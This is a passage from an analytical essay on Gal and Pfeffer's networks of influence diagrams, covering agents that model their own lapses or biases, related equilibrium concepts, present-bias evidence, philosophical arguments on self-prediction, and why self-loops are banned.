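| Advertise and increase production | 70 | −70 | 28 |
| Advertise and hold production | 50 | −40 | 23 |
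| Increase production only | 80 | −60 | 10 |
| Do neither | 60 | −30 | 15 |

With these payoffs, the company should advertise and increase production. The bias would lead it to do that, so the bias gives it no reason to give up advertising. The journal's edition of Gal and Pfeffer's paper has the same payoffs, so the mistake was not introduced in a later copy.

Changing one number repairs the example. Suppose the company loses 150, not 70, when it advertises, increases production and then sells little. The expected profit from advertising and increasing is now 0.7 × 70 − 0.3 × 150 = 4, and the other three figures stay as they are. A biased company still increases production, because with a 0.9 chance of high sales it expects 48 from increasing and 41 from holding. (Any loss between about 113 and 220 gives the reported pattern. A loss of 170 would do, so perhaps the printers dropped a digit,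 but that is only a guess.)

An unbiased company now advertises, holds production and earns 23. A company that knows it will be biased doesn't advertise, because it would earn only 4 if it did and earns 15 by doing neither. A company that will be biased but doesn't know it advertises, hoping to earn 23, and earns 4. The bias costs the company 8 if the executives foresee it and 19 if they don't.

The executives may also be unsure whether the bias will occur. If they expect it with probability b, advertising is worth 4b + 23(1 − b) = 23 − 19b, which is more than 15 only if b is below 8/19, or about 0.42. Partial awareness is therefore much less useful to them than to Bob. If the bias is certain but they put its probability at 0.4, they advertise and make 4, just as they would if they were unaware of it.

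Executives could remedy the bias by not advertising, but it would be better to advertise and let someone with no stake in the campaign set production. Executives who are certain of the bias should pay up to 8 for this arrangement, while those who expect no bias need it more but would see no reason to pay for it.

### Trembling hands

Gal and Pfeffer also say that the biased company, once it has advertised, should hold production steady even though it will increase it. Their definitions don't quite imply this. If the bias is certain, the selector never copies the company's considered choice after an advertisement, so every choice there counts as a best response. Even if the bias were only likely, a company that never advertises would never face the decision, and a Nash equilibrium doesn't constrain plans for situations that never arise.

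Game theorists had met this gap decades earlier, and in 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed a remedy now known as the trembling hand. He supposed that at every decision, each available action has a small probability of being taken by mistake. Every situation in the game then comes up sometimes, so every plan affects somebody's payoff. One solves the game with these mistakes included, lets their probability shrink to zero, and keeps the strategies that the solutions approach.

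Formally, a tremble is one of Bob's lapses. An agent that trembles with probability e, and then moves at random by a fixed rule, follows the same mixture formula as an agent that sometimes falls back on an automaton. In Selten's version for sequential games, agents also take their own later trembles into account. But Selten used trembles only as a means of finding out which plans make sense for fully rational players. As the probability of trembles goes to zero, an agent's distrust of its own later choices can do little more than break ties. For instance, suppose an agent can either take 1 now or go on to a decision where one action brings 1 and the other brings nothing. The two options are equally good for an agent that never makes mistakes. If it picks the wrong action at the later decision with any positive probability ε, going on is worth 1 − ε, so it takes the 1 now, and this remains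 its choice in the limit as ε goes to zero.

Bob's 0.3 doesn't shrink to zero, and the corrected company example shows how much this can matter. The company advertises as the chance of bias goes to zero, but doesn't at any chance above 8/19.

### Mistakes that depend on what they cost

A closer relative is quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Here mistakes are permanent, and costly ones are rarer than cheap ones. In the most common version, a player takes action a with probability

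P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ_b exp(λu(b))

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a and the sum runs over all the player's actions. When λ is zero, the player chooses blindly, and as λ grows the player comes close to a best response. The payoffs themselves depend on how often everyone errs, so the error rates and the payoffs have to fit together.

In 1998 McKelvey and Palfrey extended the idea to games with several moves. A player at an early move values each action on the assumption that everyone, including that player, will sometimes err later. The theory therefore describes agents who foresee their own mistakes. For example, when λ = 0.05, the corrected company, which has no special bias, wrongly increases production after advertising with probability 0.28. This lowers the value of advertising from 23 to 17.7. If the company doesn't advertise, it makes the same mistake with probability 0.44, because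 the mistake then costs only 5, and the value of not advertising falls from 15 to 12.8. The advantage of advertising shrinks from 8 to 4.9, so the company advertises with probability 0.56, compared with 0.60 if it ignored its later mistakes.

According to Friedman (2019), Nash equilibrium assumes that players best respond to their beliefs about their opponents and that these beliefs are correct. Friedman considers both assumptions unrealistic in many contexts. Quantal response drops the assumption of exact best responses but keeps correct beliefs, including each player's beliefs about its own errors, so it cannot represent a Bob who is unaware of his own errors. A NID can, because the modeller can give Bob a separate block for what he believes.

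The two approaches also make different predictions about how people behave when the stakes change. Suppose Alice always stays put, so Bob loses 1 by pitching out. With a λ of 0.85, the quantal response formula has him pitch out with probability 0.3, the same as an automaton with that lapse rate. If the loss rises to 10, the formula has him pitch out about once in 4,800 pitches, while the automaton's rate is still 0.3. Which is more realistic depends on the lapse. Bob might well stand up to the experts in a championship final, but the pressure to follow them would probably be greater there too.

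The formula can't describe the company's bias, however, unless the modeller also changes the company's beliefs. Quantal response is a theory of random error in which the better of two actions is always the more likely one, but the biased company takes the worse action every time because it is wrong about which is better.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

Economists who study self-control have thought the most about agents who are wrong about themselves. Their main example is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. In the standard model, an agent multiplies every future cost and benefit by a factor β below 1. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) trace the idea to 1968 papers by Phelps and Pollak and by Pollak alone, which built on Strotz's 1956 paper about preferences that change over time.

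Suppose going to the gym takes effort worth 6 on the day and brings health benefits worth 8 later, and β is 0.7. A week ahead, the effort and the benefit both lie in the future, so the agent shrinks both by the same factor and wants to go. On the day, the effort counts in full but the benefit counts as only 5.6, so the agent stays at home.

The agent's prediction of its own behaviour depends on β̂, the β it thinks it will have. A sophisticated agent has β̂ = β and knows that it will stay at home, while a naive agent has β̂ = 1 and expects to go. O'Donoghue and Rabin's earlier work also allowed for partially naive agents, whose β̂ lies between the two. With β̂ = 0.8, the agent expects to value the benefit at 6.4 on the day and so expects to go. It knows it has a problem but still makes the same wrong prediction as the naive agent. As with the toothpaste executives, a little self-knowledge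 makes no difference here because the choice is all or nothing. The agent would predict correctly only if its β̂ were below 0.75.

Naive agents correspond closely to unaware ones, and sophisticated agents to aware ones. A modeller can write the gym example as a NID by giving the agent a second block for the day of the visit, with the later benefits multiplied by β. Bob's case differs mainly in that he thinks the pitch-out is wrong even as he calls it. The agent who skips the gym is doing what it prefers at that moment, and the choice looks like a lapse only from the standpoint of the week before. A NID records both sets of payoffs but does not determine which should count as the agent's real interests.

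Sophistication can also have a cost of its own over many periods, because an agent's distrust of its later selves may sustain itself.

### How well people predict their own lapses

Whether to model people as aware or unaware is an empirical question that behaviour alone may not settle. An aware Bob with a lapse rate of 0.1 pitches out exactly as often as a Bob who never lapses, so even years of data on his calls would not reveal the lapse. Researchers therefore ask people what they will do and compare the answers with what they actually do.

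The best-known field evidence comes from *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006), which used the records of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs where staff swiped each member's card at every visit. Two of the clubs sold a ten-visit pass for 100 dollars as well as monthly memberships at 70 to 85 dollars. Members who paid the monthly fee without an employer subsidy averaged 4.4 visits a month over the first half-year, at more than 17 dollars a visit. Eighty percent of them would have paid less with the pass. Over a whole membership, the average monthly member spent roughly 1,400 dollars, about 600 more than the same visits would have cost with passes.

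A sophisticated person might choose such a flat-fee contract without misjudging themselves, because visits that cost nothing extra are harder to skip. But members also took more than two full months, on average, to cancel after their last visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier read this as a sign that people overestimate how promptly they will cancel, though forgetting to cancel would have the same effect.

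"Paying Not to Go to the Gym" also reports a survey of 48 people in a shopping mall. Those who belonged to a health club expected to go 9.5 times in the coming month on average, while the average in the club records was 4.17. These figures are the most relevant here but also the weakest, because they come from two different groups of people, and nobody tracked how often the people in the mall went to the gym. It is also unclear what the respondents were wrong about. They may have overestimated their self-control, which would be a mistake about how they would decide, or they may have thought that exercising would be easier than it is, which would not.

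Laboratory experiments can compare people's predictions with their own later choices. In Augenblick and Rabin's (2019) *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, 100 participants transcribed text for pay over seven weeks. At various wages, they chose how many tasks to do immediately and on later dates, and predicted their own future choices. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for any later date, which gives an estimate of 0.83 for β. They showed little sign of anticipating this difference in their predictions. According to a version of the abstract on Rabin's website, the individual estimates imply that participants understood 9 to 18 percent of their present bias, which corresponds to a β̂ of about 0.97 or 0.98, close to fully naive.

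This is much better evidence than the mall survey, because the predictions and the choices come from the same people. The size of the effect is less certain, because the estimate depends on the assumption that people are equally present-biased about work and money. Without that assumption, estimates of self-knowledge can be considerably higher.

People seem to predict others' behaviour better than their own. Fedyk asked participants in a similar work experiment to predict their own behaviour and the average behaviour of everyone else. They showed virtually no awareness of their own present bias but expected it in the others. This is the unfortunate combination of an unaware Bob and an informed Alice. A gym that knows how rarely its members will come is in roughly Alice's position, and DellaVigna and Malmendier argue that we should expect firms to design their contracts accordingly.

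If Bob's true lapse rate were 0.1 and he understood 15 percent of his tendency to lapse, he would expect a rate of 0.015. He would then pitch out with probability 0.27, compared with 0.2 if he were fully aware of the tendency and 0.28 if he were unaware of it. But this applies a finding about tedious work to a baseball manager under social pressure, and nobody has shown that it transfers. The experiments also measured what people expected to do on average, not how likely they thought it was that something other than their own judgement would decide what they did, which is the probability in Bob's Mod node.

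### What the model leaves out

Gal and Pfeffer present self-modelling as a form of bounded rationality, but acknowledge that it leaves out the usual limit, which is that thinking takes time and effort. They mention Herbert Simon's tradition, in which people settle for options that are good enough, and a tradition in artificial intelligence that looks for the best program a machine can run with limited resources. They offer NIDs as a complement to both, with a way to set how far an agent departs from its best response.

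In a NID, the agent solves every block exactly, without spending any time or effort. Adding a lapse gives the agent more to work out, because a Bob who is aware of his lapses has to solve a larger diagram than a Bob who never lapses. This is an odd way to describe someone who follows the experts because he has no time to think. The modeller also sets the lapse rate, so the model can't explain why Bob lapses or how often he would lapse if thinking became easier.

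A modeller can partly fix this by giving Bob an earlier decision between thinking the call through, with a penalty for the effort, and simply taking the experts' advice. His Mod node would then depend on that decision, as the company's depends on whether it has advertised. But Bob would still work out, without penalty, whether thinking is worth the effort. Penalising that calculation too would require another decision before it, and so on.

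The 2008 paper also does not test whether a model of one's own lapses is useful in practice. Its only experiment, the rock-paper-scissors trial, was about modelling opponents. In that trial, Gal and Pfeffer's program did best against programs that predicted its next move directly from the history of play and did not account for the possibility that it was modelling them.

The same game could test self-models. Suppose a fault replaces one in ten of a program's moves with rock. In equilibrium, a player chooses rock a third of the time, so a program that knows about the fault can offset it completely by planning rock with probability 0.26. A program that doesn't know would play rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each. An opponent that noticed could play paper every time and win by 0.1 points a round on average, or about 300 points over a 3,000-round match.

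## Can someone who is deciding hold such beliefs about the decision?

Bob's plans depend on the probability, say 0.3, that he gives to one of his own actions while he is still deciding what to do. Some philosophers think that nobody can rationally hold such a probability while making up his mind. They allow that other people can have a probability for Bob's call, and that Bob can have one himself the day before. Their slogan is "deliberation crowds out prediction", and the best-known arguments for it come from Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi.

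### Bets on one's own acts

Spohn's first argument, from 1977, starts from a common way of measuring probabilities. If someone gives rain a probability of 0.7, then 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), sets the argument out roughly like this:

1. To have a probability for an event is to have a fair price for a bet on it.
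2. If the event is the agent's own act, the appeal of a bet depends on the net gain, meaning the prize minus the price, and not on the ratio of price to prize.
3. So the agent has no fair price for such a bet, and no probability for the act.

Suppose a bookmaker offers such bets to a Bob who never lapses. Alice is going to stay put and knows nothing about the bets, and a pitch-out costs Bob a dollar. One ticket costs 8 dollars and pays 10 if he pitches out. That makes pitching out worth the money, so he buys the ticket, pitches out and ends up a dollar ahead. Another ticket costs 5 cents and pays a dollar if he pitches out. He turns it down, because a gain of 95 cents doesn't cover the cost of the pitch-out. He will pay 80 percent of the prize for the first ticket but not 5 percent for the second, and no single probability of pitching out explains both choices.

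The result is different if Bob lapses with probability 0.3 regardless of the money. A prize of 50 cents is too small to make him pitch out on purpose, but he will still do so three times in ten. The ticket is therefore worth 15 cents to him, and he would buy it for less or sell it for more. This fair price matches the rate at which he will pitch out. If the prize is above a dollar, he pitches out deliberately, and the price no longer measures how likely he is to do so. For a 10-dollar prize, he would pay up to $9.30.

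Spohn's argument therefore works for the part of the call that Bob controls but not for the lapse. Levi argued that if an agent strictly prefers one of two options, its fair price for a bet on that option becomes 1, and its fair price for a bet on the other becomes 0. For small bets on a pitch-out, the lapsing Bob's fair price is 1 if he prefers to pitch out and 0.3 if he doesn't.

Hájek rejects the first premise. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he had a million dollars riding on it. The bet changes the confidence it is supposed to measure, which is a reason to distrust the measurement, but not to deny that he has a probability. Rabinowicz also examined the betting argument, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), and concluded that deliberation and self-prediction can coexist. Liu and Price defend a version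 of the thesis in *Heart of DARCness* (2019), but even they don't rest it on bets. In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018), they explain that the thesis holds if betting behaviour defines credence, but a trivial extension of the model makes it fail.

### Probabilities with nothing to do

Spohn's second argument is that an agent's probability for its own act has no use in deciding what to do. To compare two acts, the agent needs to know only how likely various results are given each act, and how much it likes those results. Nobody could work out the probability of the act from the agent's choices either, so a model of the decision should leave it out.

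Hájek answers that some decision theories do use such probabilities. Evidential decision theory, as Richard Jeffrey formulated it, finds the probability of a state given an act by dividing by the probability of the act. But Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic, which makes the division unnecessary. His better reply is that a probability can exist, and record someone's uncertainty, without guiding that person's choice. He also points out that trembling-hand equilibrium includes each player's probabilities for their own mistakes.

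Spohn is right about the comparison Bob makes at the moment of choice. Hold Alice's behaviour fixed, and let u(d) be Bob's payoff from call d. If he plans d, he can expect

(1 − e) × u(d) + e × u(pitch-out)

The second term is the same whatever Bob plans. The difference between planning d and planning d′ is therefore (1 − e) × [u(d) − u(d′)], so as long as e is below 1, e cannot change which plan is better. Bob's plan matters only if it takes effect, so he can choose as if it will. James Joyce, who defended self-prediction against Levi in 2002, agrees with Spohn to this extent. Liu and Price quote him as holding that nobody can validly infer that they should do something from how likely they are to do it.

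The lapse rate still matters to Alice, because she responds to what Bob does rather than what he plans. It also matters for earlier decisions, since the toothpaste executives need to know how likely they are to be biased later before they can decide whether to advertise.

### Being certain of choosing well

Levi's main argument doesn't depend on bets. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), was replying to Rabinowicz. He calls an option admissible if the principles of rational choice permit it. On Hájek's reading, he counts an option as available only if the agent has not ruled out taking it. The argument then runs:

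1. The principles of choice should sometimes exclude an available option.
2. An agent that assigns probabilities to its own options must be certain that it will choose rationally.
3. It is then certain that it will not take an inadmissible option.
4. So no inadmissible option is available to it, and the principles exclude nothing.

Since the last step conflicts with the first, Levi concludes that the agent should not assign the probabilities. He argues only that assigning them would leave the principles of choice with no role, not that it is inconsistent in itself.

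Bob is a counterexample to the second premise. When Alice stays put, he knows that a pitch-out is the worse call, yet he gives probability 0.3 to making it. Hájek argues that rational agents need not be so sure of themselves, because an agent's rationality is a matter of fact about which it rarely has conclusive evidence. He also questions the third step, since someone who is certain to choose well may still need time to find out which option is best. And he thinks "available" is misleading here, because a diner who is certain to order the red wine can still order the white. For self-doubt, though, only the second premise matters, because anyone who accepts it has already denied that a rational agent can be in Bob's position.

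Following Joyce, Hájek adds that a deliberating agent has better evidence about its choice than any onlooker, because it can also observe its own inclinations. This is plausible for what Bob intends to do, but less plausible for whether he will do it. Fedyk's participants expected present bias in other people but almost none in themselves, so Alice may well estimate Bob's lapse rate better than he does.

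### The defence from transparency

One of Hájek's objections is that the thesis makes probabilities vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends. The gaps also spread to events that depend on the choice. Someone choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, whose wife will worry only if he picks Iraq, could have no probability for her worrying. Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. A detective who was 75 percent confident that the butler did it, and is still thinking through new evidence, has no settled figure either. Their reply makes the gaps look harmless, but it applies to any slow thinker and doesn't explain why choosing should be special.

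Liu and Price draw on the philosopher Richard Moran's account of transparency. People normally work out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true, not by examining their own minds. Likewise, they answer "What will I do?" by considering what they have reason to do. Liu and Price imagine a guesthouse owner who asks a guest whether he will have toast this morning and whether he expects to order it. While the guest is deciding, the second question just repeats the first. A phone that predicts his order doesn't change this, because the phone isn't responsible for the decision. Their version of the thesis therefore excludes only evidence-based credences about an act, held while the agent is deliberating about it. An agent can still know what it will do because it has decided, even tentatively, and can keep a record of what it thought before.

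Bob's question "Will I pitch out?" is only partly transparent. He can answer one part by deciding, but he can't find out whether he will give in to the experts by thinking about Alice's runner. Moran accepts that a person can have purely predictive knowledge of what he will do, though not in the normal case of free action. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which neuroscientists implant a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She can predict the walk without having decided to take it. Bob's automaton is like a chip that takes over three times in ten.

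A critic could object that giving in to the experts is something Bob does for a reason, to avoid blame, and that if he treats it as a fact to plan around, he may be excusing himself from trying to resist. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) takes the middle position that people may use self-predictions when they deliberate, but that the standards for a fully rational and strong-willed person keep some force even for those who fall short. By those standards, the toothpaste company should advertise and hold production, but given its bias, it should do neither. A NID that includes the bias produces only the second answer, and a modeller who also wants the first has to solve the problem again without the bias. The notation provides no way to weigh the two answers against each other.

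### Which versions Bob's beliefs contradict

In the converted diagram, the node for Bob's considered choice has no probability until someone solves the model, while his Mod node has a probability from the start. Together they give the act a probability of (1 − e) × θ + e. While θ is open, the act's probability can be anything from 0.3 to 1. If Bob settles on an ordinary pitch, it is 0.3.

A lapse always brings a pitch-out, so Bob has to give the pitch-out a probability of at least 0.3 before he has decided anything. This contradicts the strict thesis that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for its acts. A defender could reply that Bob is deliberating about his plan, and that he has no probability for that. This seems reasonable, but it gives up the claim about acts. Liu and Price defend a narrower version, which is compatible with Bob's beliefs if it concerns only what he will decide.

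In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), a reply to Hájek, Vavova instead states the thesis as a ban on taking into account evidence about what one is likely to do. She thinks Hájek overlooks the thesis's most plausible form. Bob breaks this ban if he expects to lapse one time in ten and cuts his planned pitch-out rate from 0.2 to 0.111 so that Alice can't exploit him, because he is using a prediction about the call he is planning. It is hard to see what he has done wrong, and he hasn't committed Joyce's fallacy, because he doesn't treat the likelihood of a pitch-out as a reason to call one.

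The ban matters less for earlier decisions, because defenders of the thesis accept that people can predict choices they are not yet deliberating about. The executives can therefore predict their own bias when they decide whether to advertise. The only complication is that solving a NID settles both decisions together, and executives who settle their whole plan in advance are in a sense deliberating about production too.

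### Players who know their own type

In a Bayesian game, each player is assumed to know its own type. Player i's beliefs about the other players' types, pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ), are conditional on its own type, tᵢ, so the notation cannot express doubt about tᵢ.

This can change what an agent does. Suppose the toothpaste executives put the chance of bias at 0.3, with the corrected payoffs. They advertise, and expect 23 − 19 × 0.3 = 17.3. Suppose instead that a modeller treats "prone to the bias" and "immune" as two types of company. Each company knows its type from the start, so the immune one advertises and earns 23, while the prone one doesn't and earns 15. The average is 20.6, and the extra 3.3 comes from self-knowledge the executives don't have. To represent them correctly, the modeller has to treat the bias as a chance event after the decision to advertise, not as part of the company's type.

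Foxabbott and colleagues build a similar rule, the coherence condition, into their incomplete-information MAIDs. It requires agents to know their own beliefs. The AI system under evaluation in their example satisfies this condition. The system is certain of a mistaken model, F, both in F and in the true model, T. Its beliefs are therefore the same in both models, so it is right about its own beliefs even though it is wrong about the game.

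The condition would fail if the system were certain of F in T but gave each model a probability of one half in F. In T, it would then be certain that it gave each model a probability of one half, although it was actually certain of F.

A person can know their own beliefs in this sense and still be ignorant, to any degree, of their decision procedure. A modeller can add a chance event that overrides Bob's choice with probability 0.3 in T and 0 in F. An aware Bob is certain of T and an unaware Bob is certain of F, and both satisfy the condition. Bob would violate it only if he were mistaken about what he currently believes, for instance if he thought he expected to lapse when he didn't.

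The toothpaste company is harder to fit into this framework, because Foxabbott and colleagues give each agent one set of beliefs about the models and use it to evaluate the agent's whole policy. The company's estimate of sales rises from 0.7 to 0.9 after it advertises, without any new evidence, so a modeller would need to treat the company as a second agent with its own beliefs when it sets production.

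### Whether NIDs and Bayesian games are equally expressive

Gal and Pfeffer call Bayesian games just as expressive as NIDs, but their theorem covers only the translation from Bayesian games to NIDs, so it does not show that Bayesian games can represent doubt about oneself. The proof gives each type its own block. In the game where Alice's runner may be hurt, Bob has one block and Alice has two. A chance node in Bob's block picks "healthy" or "hurt" with equal probability, and his Mod node for the steal points to the matching block of Alice's. Every player's Mod node for its own decision puts probability 1 on the block that contains the node. The construction therefore uses no self-modelling, and the theorem does not cover agents like Bob.

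For the other direction, Gal and Pfeffer convert the NID into a MAID, the MAID into a game tree, and the tree into a table with one row or column for each complete plan. They count this table as a Bayesian game in which everyone has a single type. For the one-pitch game with e = 0.3, the table of Alice's average payoffs is small:

| | Bob plans a pitch-out | Bob plans an ordinary pitch |
|---|---|---|
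| Alice steals | −3 | −0.2 |
| Alice stays | 1 | 0.3 |

Alice should stay and Bob should plan an ordinary pitch, which loses him 0.3, as before. But the table doesn't show that Bob ever lapses. It would look the same if he always carried out his plans and ordinary pitches had different payoffs. In the equilibrium, Bob chooses the ordinary pitch with probability 1, and his actual pitch-out rate of 0.3 doesn't appear.

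The translation therefore preserves payoffs and best responses but loses the strategy actually played. It also does not meet the definition of equivalence in Gal and Pfeffer's theorem, which requires a type's equilibrium strategy to equal both the best response and the actually played strategy of the matching agent. Bob's best response is to pitch out with probability 0, but he actually does so with probability 0.3, so no strategy can equal both. The two formalisms are equally expressive only in a looser sense, in that a Bayesian game can reproduce the strategic problem if the modeller keeps a separate record of what the plans stand for.

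The table can also become very large. If a manager observes five yes-or-no facts before choosing between two calls, there are 32 situations to plan for and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) complete plans. Gal and Pfeffer say the growth is exponential at both steps, from the diagram to the tree and from the tree to the table. They call this a brute-force method and say more compact translations may exist.

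### Whether NIDs assume a common prior

Foxabbott and colleagues write that NIDs assume a common prior, a single distribution that every agent updates on its private information to form its beliefs. Gal and Pfeffer's slow runner example counts against this, because Bob is certain that the runner is slow but gives probability 0.8 to Alice being certain that the runner is fast.

These beliefs cannot come from a common prior that gives positive probability to Bob having the information he has. Such a prior would also give positive probability to the runner being slow while Alice is certain that he is fast. But Alice's certainty would have to come from the same prior, so the prior would have to give that case probability zero.

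Foxabbott and colleagues use much the same reasoning to show that their AI example has no common prior. In their notation, a prior p has to satisfy

p(S′) = Σ_S P_i^S(S′) × p(S)

for every agent i and model S′, where P_i^S(S′) is the probability that agent i gives to S′ when S is the correct model. The AI system gives T probability zero in both models, so p(T) has to be zero, although T is the true model and the human evaluator is certain of it.

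Gal and Pfeffer are therefore right about their own formalism. Every NID converts into a single MAID with one distribution over all its chance nodes, and Foxabbott and colleagues may have been thinking of that diagram. But the MAID has a separate node for the runner's speed in each block, one fixed at "slow" and the other at "fast", so a joint distribution over the two nodes is not a belief about the runner that Alice and Bob share. The link with Bayesian games doesn't bring in a common prior either, because Gal and Pfeffer define those games with a separate distribution pᵢ for each player and don't require them to agree.

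## Why one agent may not model itself all the way round a loop

In the examples so far, Bob deliberates only in block K, and if he lapses, the automaton L supplies a pitch-out. Suppose instead that Bob deliberates in L as well. K is his calm view of the game, and L is his gut feeling, in which the runner looks faster than he is. In K, Bob suspects that he will end up going with his gut, and in L, he suspects that he will end up doing what he calculated in K. Neither suspicion is strange by itself, but a NID is not allowed to contain both.

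### The rule

Gal and Pfeffer require that a NID contain "no cycle in which the same agent is modeling itself at each edge", where an edge is an arrow between blocks. A self-loop is a series of two or more different blocks

K₁ → K₂ → … → Kₘ → K₁

in which every arrow carries the same label {α, D}, for the agent who holds the belief and the decision it concerns, and α is the owner of D. Bob's two suspicions make a self-loop of length two, because the arrow from K to L and the arrow back from L to K both carry the label {Bob, PitchOut}. The size of the probabilities makes no difference. A one percent suspicion in each block is enough to break the rule.

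When a block's Mod node points to the block itself, Bob does what he judges best there. This is the ordinary case and does not count as a self-loop. A cycle is also allowed if different agents hold the beliefs along it. For example, Bob may think in K that he could go with his gut, while the Alice in L thinks he is using K. The labels are then {Bob, PitchOut} and {Alice, PitchOut}, so Bob models himself on only one of the two arrows. The definition also requires the same decision D all the way round, which the sentence quoted above leaves out.

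### Two blocks that defer to each other

The trouble is easiest to see if Bob is sure in K that he decides by L, and sure in L that he decides by K. In the converted diagram, his action node in K copies his action node in L, which copies his action node in K. Each node is a correct copy of the other if both are "pitch out", and also if both are "ordinary pitch".

Bob's considered choices can't break the tie, because neither selector copies them. Even if he concluded in both blocks that a pitch-out would be a disaster, the model would still allow one. If someone asked Bob what he was going to do, he couldn't give an informative answer.

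Now let Bob be less than certain. In K he defers to L with probability p, and in L he defers to K with probability q. The two Mod nodes have four joint values:

| Mod node in K | Mod node in L | Probability | Bob's call in K | Bob's call in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | L | (1 − p)(1 − q) | his choice in K | his choice in L |
| K | K | (1 − p)q | his choice in K | his choice in K |
| L | L | p(1 − q) | his choice in L | his choice in L |
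| L | K | pq | the same as in L | the same as in K |

In the first three rows, at least one block uses its own considered choice, which determines the call in both blocks. In the last row, each call is a copy of the other, so nothing determines either one.

The product formula for Bayesian networks turns this gap into a wrong total. Suppose there are n possible calls, and hold Bob's two considered choices fixed. In each of the first three rows, exactly one pair of calls agrees with the selectors, so the row contributes its own probability. Together these rows contribute 1 − pq. In the last row, any pair of matching calls agrees with the selectors. There are n such pairs, so the row contributes npq. The sum over all rows is

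(1 − pq) + npq = 1 + pq(n − 1)

This holds for any considered choices, so averaging over them doesn't change the result. With two calls and p = q = 0.5, the total is 1.25. This agrees with the earlier formula for two yes-or-no variables that depend on each other, 1 + (a − b)(c − d), because here a − b is p and c − d is q.

The total equals 1 only if p or q is zero, in which case there is no loop, or if Bob has only one possible call. It is never below 1, because the selectors copy choices and never reverse them, so a loop of this kind fails only by having too many solutions. If the loop runs through more blocks, pq becomes the product of all the deferral probabilities, because a single block that uses its own choice is enough to fix the rest. With two possible calls, a loop of three blocks that each defer with probability 0.1 has a total of 1.001, so the error is small but the result is still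 not a probability distribution.

Without a distribution, expected utility is undefined, and so is equilibrium. Using the weights anyway gives absurd results. Suppose every outcome of the pitch is worth 10 to Bob. If the weights add up to 1.25, the pitch would be worth 12.5. If Bob could instead hand the call to an assistant and get 10 for certain, he would seem to do better by keeping it and getting caught in the loop. If all these outcomes were worth −10 instead, he would seem to do better by handing the call over.

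Dividing all the weights by their total would change the beliefs that the modeller put in. With two calls and p = q = 0.5, the last row has a weight of 0.5 out of 1.25, so its probability rises from 0.25 to 0.4. The probability that Bob defers in K then rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With ten possible calls it would be about 0.85, so Bob would become more likely to distrust his calculation just because he had more calls to choose from.

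### The proof that nothing else goes wrong

Gal and Pfeffer prove in Theorem 3.1 that converting a NID into a MAID does not introduce a cycle. This is not obvious, because the conversion adds many arrows, both within blocks and between them. In their appendix, they number every node and check which arrows lead to a higher number. For the one-pitch game, the proof goes as follows.

1. Each block is a MAID and has no cycle, so its nodes can be numbered in such a way that every arrow goes from a lower number to a higher one. Let Mod[Bob, PitchOut] be 1, Steal 2, PitchOut 3, and the two payoffs 4 and 5.
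2. In the converted diagram, copies of chance and utility nodes keep their numbers. The node for Bob's considered choice, BR[PitchOut], gets the number 3. The node for what Bob does gets 3⅓, and the node for what Alice expects him to do gets 3⅔.
3. Every arrow inside a converted block now goes up. Bob's considered choice leads to what he does (3 to 3⅓), which leads to what Alice expects (3⅓ to 3⅔), and the payoffs come later, at 4 and 5. So there is no cycle inside a block.
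4. An arrow between blocks links two nodes for the same decision. If it starts at Bob's action node in one block and ends at Alice's expectation in another, it goes up from 3⅓ to 3⅔. If it starts at an automaton, it also goes up, because the automaton's node has the number 3. But if it runs from Bob's action node in one block to his action node in another, it stays at 3⅓.
5. A cycle has to come back to the number it started from, so it can't include any arrow that goes up. It must consist entirely of arrows between one agent's own action nodes for a single decision.
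6. The arrow from Bob's action node in L to his action node in K exists only because Bob, in K, gives L positive probability. A cycle of such arrows is therefore a self-loop in the NID, traced backwards. The NID has no self-loops, so the converted diagram has no cycles.

The fractions make room for two extra nodes between a decision and what follows it. They also show why it matters whose decision it is. Alice's expectation of Bob's call can depend on nodes in any number of blocks, but no arrow leads from it back to what Bob does on that pitch, so it never influences that call.

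Step 4 assumes that a single numbering works for all the blocks. This assumption fails if two blocks put the same decisions in opposite orders. Gal and Pfeffer number each block separately and don't state the assumption.

### Where a chain of self-models ends

The rule also guarantees that any chain of Bob's beliefs about which block he uses for the pitch comes to an end. The chain can start in any block, and each move goes to a different block that Bob gives positive probability. Without self-loops, it never returns to a block it has left, so in an NID with m blocks it ends after at most m − 1 moves. It ends either in a block where Bob is certain that he follows his own judgement or in an automaton.

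This is why we can always work out what Bob will do. For example, he might slip from K into L with probability 0.3, and from L into an automaton M with probability 0.5. The call then comes from his judgement in K with probability 0.7, from his judgement in L with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and from the automaton with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, for a total of 1.

In the self-loop, the same calculation leaves some of the probability unaccounted for. Bob's call in K comes from his judgement in K with probability 1 − p, and from his judgement in L with probability p(1 − q). These add up to 1 − pq. With the remaining probability pq, the call doesn't come from any judgement or rule.

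### Two agents who model each other

A ban on all cycles would be easier to state, but it would exclude ordinary strategic reasoning, in which Alice thinks about what Bob thinks about Alice, and so on without end. Gal and Pfeffer consider it vital to allow such reasoning, because Bayesian games can express it and they want NIDs to be able to represent every Bayesian game. Their translation of Bayesian games into NIDs is full of cycles. When Alice's runner may be hurt, Bob's block points to both of Alice's blocks, and each of hers points back to his. Even with one type per player, the translation has two blocks that point to each other.

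The paper's example of a cycle extends the case of the slow runner, in which Bob gives probability 0.8 to Alice using a block where the runner is fast. In the extended version, Alice, in that block, believes Bob is using the block where the runner is slow, so each block refers to the other.

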